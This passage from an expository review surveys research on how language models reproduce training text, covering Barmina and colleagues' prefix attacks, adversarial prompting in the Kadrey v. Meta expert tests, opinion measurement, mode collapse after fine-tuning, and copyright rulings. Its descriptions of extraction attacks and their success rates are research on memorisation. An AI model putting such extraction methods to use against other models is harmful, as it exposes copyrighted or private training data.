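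In the later version, Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage occurs by chance. They compared each of the 30 same-author books with answers that the retrained models had written from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, nearly a third of the 35.2% in the main test. Before retraining, GPT-4o averaged only about 7% on the same 30 books, even with the right summaries. Retraining therefore seems to raise coverage even when there is nothing to recite, probably because the models start to write more like novelists. The real false-positive rate is probably higher than 11.1%, since a summary of the right book also supplies its names and events.

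Liu and colleagues tested whether the summaries leaked text by checking whether those that shared more with their excerpts led to longer recitations. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. However, they used only the longest match for each excerpt, so the result is little evidence about the short matches that make up most of the coverage. A leak from the summary can't easily explain answers that recited the wrong part of the book, so these answers are better evidence that the longer passages were memorised. Of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from an excerpt other than the one summarised. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

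Coverage of each book was also closely correlated across the three models, at 0.90 or higher. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of shared training data, which is probably right for the long passages. But books in plain, conventional prose would also get more short matches from every model.

The later version still tests only books that appeared before the models' training data ended, and it gives no figure for the cost. Its abstract still claims 85–90%, as does the abstract by Liu and colleagues in the listings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The paper does not cite Cooper's critique, and its authors do not seem to have replied to him elsewhere. A comparison with books published after the training data ended looks feasible, since the 81 books include work by Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins, whose 2025 novels served as controls for Llama.

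Until someone makes that comparison, the long runs are the best guide to how much these models have memorised. Counting only runs of at least 20 words would give an average of about 6% for the books by other authors, and the usual 37-word minimum would give between 2.7% and about 6%. A model can memorise passages that it almost never produces exactly, as Llama did with *The Da Vinci Code*, so the true share may be considerably higher, but short matches can't show by how much.

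Even a long recitation doesn't show which copy of a text the model learned from. Liu and colleagues argue that the models probably trained on complete pirated books, since 80 of the 81 books are in pirated collections that developers are known or alleged to have used. They also searched for the longest recited passages in two collections of web pages. About 61% were missing, but this fell to 26% when they ignored punctuation and capitalisation. Some of the remaining passages may also have been online. The paper's example of a missing passage, from *Divergent*, was on a website in one of the collections, but extra text on the page had interrupted the match.

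## How much training text appears in ordinary use

A chatbot's answer may contain passages from its training data even when the user isn't trying to extract them and only wants a cover letter or an explanation of inflation. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad measurement of this in chat models. It defines "non-adversarial reproduction" as a model repeating training text word for word in response to natural, harmless prompts.

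### Harmless requests to chat models

Aerni and colleagues wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks and sent them to 11 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. The tasks were creative (such as short stories and satire), expository (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles) or argumentative (such as film reviews and recommendation letters).

Since these models' training corpora are secret, the researchers searched ten terabytes of public web text from before April 2022 for passages from the models' answers. They counted a passage as reproduced if at least 50 characters in a row (about eight or nine words) matched exactly. The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that fall in such passages. They left out refusals and discounted wording the model could have copied from the prompt.

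The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest passages the researchers examined contained code, although none of the tasks was a coding task.

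These figures miss some copying because the web sample lacks private and newer text. But 15% is not the share of text that a model has memorised, because the 50-character threshold is only a quarter to a third as long as the usual 50-token minimum, and some matches are phrases that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Other matches appear on only a handful of web pages.

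One task helps estimate how much memorisation contributes to the overlap. The researchers asked for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. A model can't have memorised reports of events that happened after its training, so about half of the overlap for earlier events could occur without the model having memorised reports of them. This estimate is crude because each group had only 20 prompts.

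Any single figure for how much chatbots copy depends heavily on what people ask them to write. Expository writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit writing forum had no 50-character match, while half of the fictional travel blog posts had more than 5% overlap.

Aerni and colleagues also analysed 72,839 answers from two public collections of real chatbot conversations to check that their own prompts weren't unusual. The overlap rates were similar, though these conversations involved older models.

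### Comparison with human writers

People also repeat common phrases, so an overlap rate means little without a human baseline. Aerni and colleagues collected stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. In all three groups, the median human text had no overlap with the web sample, while the models' medians reached as high as 7.5%.

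The average overlap for human film reviews was still above 7%, because a few reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews the researchers checked with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. Most people copied nothing and a few copied almost everything, whereas the models often reused a little existing text.

Earlier comparisons of model and human text gave different answers for short and long sequences of words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that small models trained on Wikipedia wrote fewer new two-word sequences than people did (2–3%, compared with 6% in human text from the same source), but their text was more original than human text for sequences of more than six words. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill and Elazar (2024) found the opposite in Pythia,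 a family of open base models whose text was more original than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less original for longer ones. Larger Pythia models were less original, so the growth of models since 2021 may explain part of the reversal.

The comparison also depends on which human writers are chosen. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compared models with professional writers and historical figures on novels, poems and speeches. The researchers searched 900 million web documents for matching sequences of five or more words and combined the results into a score that rises as a text shares less with the web. The human writers scored 66.2% higher than the models on average. They were deliberately chosen for being accomplished, so the result doesn't show that chatbots are less original than ordinary people. The Reddit posts are a better baseline for comparing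 chatbots with ordinary people.

### Asking a model not to copy

Telling a model to be original sometimes reduces how much online text it reproduces. Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their experiment but told the models to write nothing that could be found online. The average overlap rate fell from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

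Two other studies found that instructions made almost no difference in creative writing. Lu and colleagues told ChatGPT to be bold and creative, which did not significantly change its score. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) told Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, not to copy. The share of its 11-word sequences that also appeared in the Pile, a public collection of training text, fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%. The instruction helped somewhat more when they gave Tulu the start of a web text, reducing the share of texts it continued in largely the original words from 19.9% to 16.0%. The type of task may therefore explain part of the disagreement, since Aerni and colleagues included tutorials and encyclopedia articles, where models copied more.

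Further training had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained Tulu to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages to the passages themselves, which lowered the share of copied 11-word sequences in creative writing to 5.5%. The training also reduced the model's success rate on a legitimate task, reciting the opening of a famous book or poem on request, from 28.0% to 5.5%.

They then trained another version of the model to copy or paraphrase depending on a standing instruction. This version recited 27.5% of the famous texts when the instruction allowed copying and 10.5% when it didn't. The weights were the same in both cases, so the training had taught the model when to recite the texts and had not erased them.

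### The same model with and without an attack

Aerni and colleagues didn't attack the models they tested, so their results can't show how much more an attacker would have obtained. Barmina and colleagues made that comparison with three base models whose training corpora are public. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text.

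They gave each model five kinds of input:

- no prompt, only the marker that opens a document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence from a collection written by volunteers
- a sentence from a source the model had not seen but that resembled its training data, such as a new Wikipedia article
- the first 50 tokens of a random training document, which is a prefix attack

The prefix attack measures capability, and the other four inputs measure propensity. The researchers removed any everyday or related sentence that appeared in the corpus, because it could have worked like a prefix attack. They collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of input and searched the full corpus for matches.

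The table shows the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus. The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish training text.

| Input | Comma | DFM Decoder, English text | DFM Decoder, Danish text | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
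| Related sentence | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Prefix attack | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

When models were prompted with natural sentences, long matches appeared in 0.4–2.8% of outputs, compared with 9.0–13.6% under prefix attacks. With no prompt, three of the four rates were higher than under attack. The fourth, DFM Decoder's 1.9% for English, was low mainly because the model usually writes Danish without a prompt.

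Barmina and colleagues summarise each comparison in a score:

propensity score = propensity / (propensity + capability)

Both quantities come from the same measure of copying. A score of 0 means that the model copied nothing without an attack, 0.5 means that it copied the same amount with and without one, and a score above 0.5 means that it copied more without one.

Their main measure adapts near-verbatim recall. It divides the number of matching words by the length of the output, not the length of a book, and averages the result over the matching documents. For Comma, the value was 0.035 with no prompt and 0.029 under attack, so the score is

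0.035 / (0.035 + 0.029) ≈ 0.55

The 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.61, which is compatible with equal copying in both settings. Only OLMo 3 without a prompt was clearly above 0.5 on this measure, at 0.74. Scores for natural sentences ranged from 0.02 to 0.20.

After everyday sentences, Comma and OLMo 3 copied at almost the same low rate (0.0023 and 0.0021), but their scores were 0.07 and 0.20. OLMo 3's score is higher because the prefix attack extracted less training text from it. The score therefore doesn't show how much a model copies, and someone worried about leaks also needs the underlying rates.

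Much of the text that the models produced without a prompt was boilerplate. For each model and setting, the researchers inspected 100 outputs with matches, mostly those with the longest matches. About half of Comma's were licences and code, 72 of OLMo's were coding exercises or other code, and most of DFM Decoder's Danish outputs were standard notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers.

When OLMo was given no prompt, about 82% of its outputs looked like code. Excluding outputs that looked like code, 8.7% of outputs without a prompt had a long match, compared with 6.3% of outputs from prefix attacks. The 41.4% figure therefore mostly reflects code, although OLMo still copied somewhat more without a prompt than under attack.

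In theory, a base model that receives only the opening marker should produce each kind of document about as often as it occurs in the corpus. Dolma 3 is mostly web pages, but 82% of the output was code, which suggests that even a base model's unprompted text isn't a fair sample of its training data. The sampling settings may be partly responsible, because they favoured likely tokens and boilerplate is very predictable.

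### Why an attack doesn't always give an upper bound

An attack gives an upper bound on what a model will do in ordinary use if the attacker may try every possible input, because those inputs include an empty prompt and every ordinary question. A particular attack needn't give such a bound.

Most attempts in a prefix attack on random documents use text that the model has barely memorised. Barmina and colleagues tested Comma on 1,000 sequences, of which 938 occurred only once in the corpus. The model continued these correctly 0.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the 26 sequences that occurred at least ten times. Without a prompt, nothing steers the model towards rare documents, so it can produce the text it has memorised best.

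Repetition isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers counted only matches whose first 50 tokens occurred once in the corpus, Comma still produced them more often without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than under attack (5.1%).

The usual test of a prefix attack compares each output only with its source document, so it can also miss most of the copying the attack causes. Only 1.0–2.2% of outputs under attack continued the source document correctly for 50 tokens, while 9.0–13.6% contained a long match from somewhere in the corpus, so most of the copied text came from other documents.

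For ordinary chatbot use, the results for natural sentences are more relevant than the results without a prompt, because users nearly always type something. The attack produced far more copying on those inputs, but repeated requests narrow the gap. When the researchers sampled ten outputs for each natural sentence, 3.3–7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long match.

### Chat models and their real training data

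Aerni and colleagues tested chat models but had to use a substitute for the training corpus. Barmina and colleagues searched the real corpora but tested only base models, and they warn that later training could change the results in either direction. Estimating how much a chat model copies from its own training data requires comparing its output with its real training corpus, and several studies have done part of this.

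*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version on three creative tasks. The table shows the share of five-word sequences that did not appear in the data from either pretraining or later training.

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a story | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 41.3% | 70.5% |
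| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 52.0% | 55.9% |

Later training made the output more original on every task. For poetry, the instruction-tuned model even used more new sequences than the reference answers, where 35.8% of sequences were new. But five-word matches are mostly ordinary phrases, so these figures are weak evidence about the copying of long passages. The study also covers only one pair of models.

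Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo before and after preference training. The training lowered the models' originality scores by 30.1% on average when only exact matches counted, and by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection rather than the models' own training data.

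That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also searched a substitute corpus and used the same kinds of creative writing as Lu and colleagues, but found that later training reduced copying. The share of 11-word sequences found in the Pile fell from 17.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 8.7% for Tulu 3. Preference training may make models use more stock phrases but recite fewer long passages. This would fit the results of Lu and of Chen, but not the gain in originality that Padmakumar and colleagues found for short phrases. The studies also used different models with different training, so the effect may depend on how the models were trained.

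*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by meaning, which also detects paraphrases. The researchers searched the full pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, for the passages closest to each output. They divided each output's similarity score by the median score of human texts outside the corpus, so a score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as a typical new human text is.

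When SmolLM continued a long human text, its output scored about 1. Without a prompt, its output was closer to the corpus, as Barmina and colleagues found for exact copying. Instruction-tuned versions produced text further from the corpus than base versions did. However, the researchers searched only the pretraining data, so text that resembled the fine-tuning examples could have seemed new. The largest model had only 1.7 billion weights.

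Researchers can now check a larger chat model's output against all of its training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including the data from later training, in about four and a half seconds. They designed it to let users trace phrases in individual answers. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien with a line that also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits.

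*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the same method to OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data word for word in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The share in decisions may be low simply because they are much shorter than the reasoning.

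None of these studies measures how often a large chat model recites long passages from its training data when people ask it everyday questions. Researchers could measure this by giving OLMo 2 32B Instruct the 3,696 prompts from Aerni and colleagues and searching its full training data for matches of at least 50 tokens.

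## Whether fine-tuned models share the opinions and variety of their corpus

Testing whether a model's answers have the same mix of opinions as its corpus, and vary as much, requires measuring both the model and the corpus. A search for matching strings can't show this. Researchers have often measured models, by giving them opinion polls or repeatedly asking them for a joke, but have rarely measured the corpus. They have mostly compared models with the public or with one another.

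### How to poll a language model

A poll of people produces a distribution, such as 40% for one answer and 60% for another. A language model also produces one when it answers a multiple-choice question, because it gives a probability to each answer's letter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.2 and all other text shares the remaining 0.2, the model counts as 75% for A and 25% for B. They compared refusals separately.

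Survey answers often have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than a complete contradiction. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers one step along the scale costs 0.1. With N possible answers the distance can't exceed N − 1, so they defined

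similarity = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Suppose the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers. The table compares two imaginary models with that public.

| | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth | W | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model that always gives the most popular answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
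| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

For the first model, W is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0. The model that picks at random scores higher, although it has learned nothing about what people think. A model can therefore score high by reproducing how people's opinions divide or just by spreading out its answers.

### Base and preference-trained models on Pew's questions

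Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to compare the opinions expressed by nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models, all from 2022 or earlier, with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. The table gives the similarity scores of three OpenAI models. Two are base models, ada and a much larger one. OpenAI had trained the third, text-davinci-003, on human preferences.

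| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

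In this study, text-davinci-003 was further from every ideological group than davinci was, and the difference between the two models was smallest for liberals. It was also closer to liberals than to conservatives. People often cite the study as evidence that preference training makes models liberal, which is a broader claim than the scores support.

Text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among liberals as a group. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement that exists within those groups.

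The base models' higher scores are weak evidence that they had learned what the public thinks. Ada had the highest scores in the table, but it was the only model that didn't improve when the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. It may have been spreading its answers out with little regard for the question. The other models improved modestly, but the gaps between groups remained.

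It is uncertain how today's chatbots would score on the same questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) review more recent work in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and conclude that large commercial models consistently lean left, while smaller open models are more mixed. This supports the direction of the earlier finding, but provides little evidence about whether current models still choose the same answer nearly every time.

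### A public is not a corpus

Unlike the people Pew interviews, the people who write web pages are not a sample of American adults. If 70% of the texts about some law in a corpus support it, while 55% of the public does, a model that mirrored the corpus perfectly would misrepresent the public. So text-davinci-003's low scores don't show how far it had moved from its training data, which OpenAI had not released.

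Ceron and colleagues measured both sides for three families of open models. They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from the training data, leaving out code and mathematics, and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 6% of the documents from Dolma 3, the main corpus of OLMo 3, leaned one way or the other. They also recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration, and scored each dataset on each policy:

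stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

They scored the models on the same policies using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each, because a model's apparent opinion can change with the wording. The table shows how each model's stances correlated with those of the data used at that stage of its training.

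| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation of stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 7B, base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B, base | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B, base | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data | OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3's preference data | OLMo 3 7B after preference training | 4.46 | 0.93 |

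OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, so its political direction predates fine-tuning. This is the best evidence so far that a tuned model's opinions can resemble those of its corpus. But each correlation rests on only eight policies and ignores how strong the opinions are. Suppose 60% of a corpus's relevant documents support one policy and 45% support another, giving stances of 0.2 and −0.1. If the model's stances are 0.8 and −0.4, both are four times as strong as the corpus's, and the 60% majority has become 90%. The correlation is still 1 when every stance is scaled by the same factor, so the study can't rule out the kind of exaggeration that Santurkar and colleagues found.

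The study also lacks a matched comparison. The four pretraining datasets had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3 would probably have matched Falcon2's corpus almost as well as its own. A high correlation therefore shows that the model leans the way English-language web text generally does, not that it learned its opinions from a particular corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish a cause. In the experiments with 4chan posts, the more toxic corpus led to the less toxic finished model, which is another reason for caution.

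OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leaned left much more heavily than its pretraining corpus, although it contained less political text. On five of the eight policies, the supervised fine-tuning data took a significantly stronger stance than the corpus. Both sources leaned the same way, so the fine-tuned model's opinions could reflect either one.

### Less variety after fine-tuning

A model could share its corpus's average opinion and still give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse", because "mode" is the statistical term for the most common value. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had reinforcement learning from human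 preferences. The researchers collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

The preference-trained model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those of the supervised fine-tuned model. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. The preference-trained model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it tends to write in a similar way whatever the subject. The researchers found no clear difference when the models followed general instructions, though they suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. They made no comparison with the base model, so the results show only the effect of adding preference training to supervised fine-tuning, not the total loss of variety since pretraining.

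*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. Two branches trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost different amounts of variety in their outputs, so the loss depends on the data as well as the method. The study also found that the loss comes from the weights, not from the format in which some versions write out their reasoning. *PRISM*, published in October 2026, still describes the loss of variety as an obstacle to reinforcement learning, because a model that keeps trying the same solution learns little from its attempts.

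### Do all chatbots give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that different models also converge on the same ideas. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and their main results cover 25 models. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

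These figures need a baseline of answers to the same request, because any two sensible answers to one request will have a lot in common. Jiang and colleagues mentioned that randomly paired answers scored only 0.1–0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

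The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 list what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weavers in 3.3%. The two-group description was wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than that description implied.

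Even so, nobody knows whether human writers would compare time to a river less than 80% of the time. People have made the comparison since Heraclitus, and a model that had learned human writing perfectly might make it most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A training corpus would be a better baseline anyway. Dolma 3 is public, so researchers could compare its metaphors about time with those that OLMo 3 writes before and after fine-tuning.

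### Why fine-tuning might narrow a model's answers

The theory of preference training suggests that a penalty for moving away from the starting model should protect variety, since equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point out that the answers may not be equally rewarded. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper models the reward as

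r(x, y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is the starting model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for ideal training gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, training raises their old probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose a model chooses among four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α is three times β, so γ is 4. Training changes the probabilities to about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The most common joke goes from being four times as likely as the rarest to 256 times as likely.

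To check whether raters have this bias, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to rate the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, so raters may partly have been rewarding better writing.

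On this account, the tuned model keeps the base model's most likely answer and loses the others. Its most common answers would resemble the corpus's, but it would understate how much the corpus's writers disagree. The account can't be complete, because supervised fine-tuning uses no preference ratings and can also narrow a model's answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of variety. Kirk and colleagues also found that increasing the penalty β reduced variety further, whereas according to the formula a larger β should bring γ closer to 1 and preserve more variety.

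None of this explains why models from different companies would give the same answer. They may share training data or have been trained on one another's output, but Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. If every model tends to give the typical answer, similar corpora could also be enough to explain the agreement.

### Getting variety back with a harmless prompt

*Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers together with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request, and the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times and named only one other state. With the new prompt, it named 20 states in 100 answers, and California came up five times.

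Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond asking for a list. On 40 questions with many correct answers, direct requests covered 10% of the possible answers on average, a plain request for a list covered 64%, and a request for a list with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting probabilities had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities.

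Rewording a request for one answer has a less clear effect on variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for metaphors in five ways, such as by telling the model to avoid what most language models would write. With the best prompts, the share of classifiable answers that expressed the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

These results, obtained without an attack, give some support to the view that fine-tuning is a thin cover. A model that says California 95 times has not forgotten the other states. But the recovered variety may not be what the fine-tuning covered up. A person who always says California when asked for one state can still list all 50, and the list would not show a suppressed habit of answering Wyoming. Listing is a different task, in which a good assistant should avoid repeating itself. The strong results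 from plain lists fit this explanation.

If the thin-cover view is right, the old answers should also return in their old proportions. Most measures of variety can't test this. Two sets of jokes can be equally varied without sharing any jokes, so a model that recovers two thirds of the base model's variety hasn't necessarily recovered two thirds of its jokes. The test with states gives the highest score to a model that names every state equally often, but a corpus almost certainly mentions California far more than Wyoming, so a model that reproduced the corpus's proportions would score lower.

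*Verbalized Sampling* had models play people who were being persuaded to give to charity, and compared their donations with those of human participants. The largest gap between the two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, fell on average from 0.39 with direct prompting to 0.20 when the models chose at random among several suggested replies. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on the human conversations, came closer still, at 0.12. So a harmless prompt can bring a tuned model's answers closer to how a particular group of people behaves. The experiment didn't address how closely those people resemble the writers of the corpus.

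## How courts treat text obtained by elaborate prompting

In copyright cases, judges have had to decide what a passage recited by a model shows. It might show that the model's weights contain a copy of the work, that ordinary users receive such passages, or only that a determined person can extract one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Most challenge the training, but a growing number concern outputs.

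Unless a defence applies, a developer whose model's weights contain a copy of a text infringed by making the model, even if nobody ever asks for the text. In that case, anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. If the weights don't contain a copy, liability depends more on how often the model produces infringing text and whether the company or the user is responsible for it. In the United States, developers also rely on fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. If an expert can extract only fragments of a book, those fragments are unlikely to replace sales of it.

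### *Kadrey v. Meta*: fifty tokens at a time

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the main claim in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Both sides had hired experts to test how much of the books Llama would reproduce.

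Meta's expert used adversarial prompts designed to make a model recite its training data, and got no more than 50 tokens of the authors' books from any Llama model. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests on the model that recited the books most readily, but she conceded that Llama would not reproduce "any significant percentage" of them. The judge sometimes wrote "50 words", though 50 tokens are only about 38 words. Meta had also trained its models not to recite copyrighted text, and the judge thought this training had worked.

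Researchers commonly count a passage as memorised if 50 tokens match, so success in 60% of tests suggests that Llama had memorised parts of these books. Judge Chhabria was considering whether the recitation could harm the books' sales. He compared it with Google Books, whose search results could show a user up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. An appeals court had found no significant harm to authors from those snippets, though it said a continuous block of that size would be very different. The 50 tokens obtained by manipulating Llama were far less than 16% of a book.

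Later research suggests that the experts' tests missed a lot of memorisation. One of the thirteen plaintiffs was Ta-Nehisi Coates, whose *We Were Eight Years in Power* was among the books that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised in the matched comparison described earlier. This doesn't contradict the ruling, because memorised text can be too improbable to obtain by asking. Lemley and Cooper, who had already extracted almost all of the first Harry Potter book from the same model, also tried to extract *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey. Given the book's opening sentences, the model output the hero's name but then a different story.

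Meta won, but Judge Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only these thirteen authors, who had "made the wrong arguments". He thought training on copyrighted books would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. That argument doesn't depend on whether the model recites the books it was trained on, and the authors had offered almost no evidence for it.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: copies assumed, outputs filtered

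Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled on a similar suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word and could have reproduced them if prompted, but he still found that training the models was fair use.

Software that filtered what users sent to the model and what it sent back was central to Judge Alsup's reasoning. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. He compared the filters to the limits Google had put on its snippets. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case", and they could still bring one if it ever did. He added that if training reasonably required making copies inside the model, those copies served the same transformative purpose as the training.

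The judge assumed that Claude's weights contained copies of the books but did not decide whether they did, and no trial tested the assumption. The ruling therefore isn't evidence that Claude had memorised the books. Anthropic settled the separate claims over its library of pirated books for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

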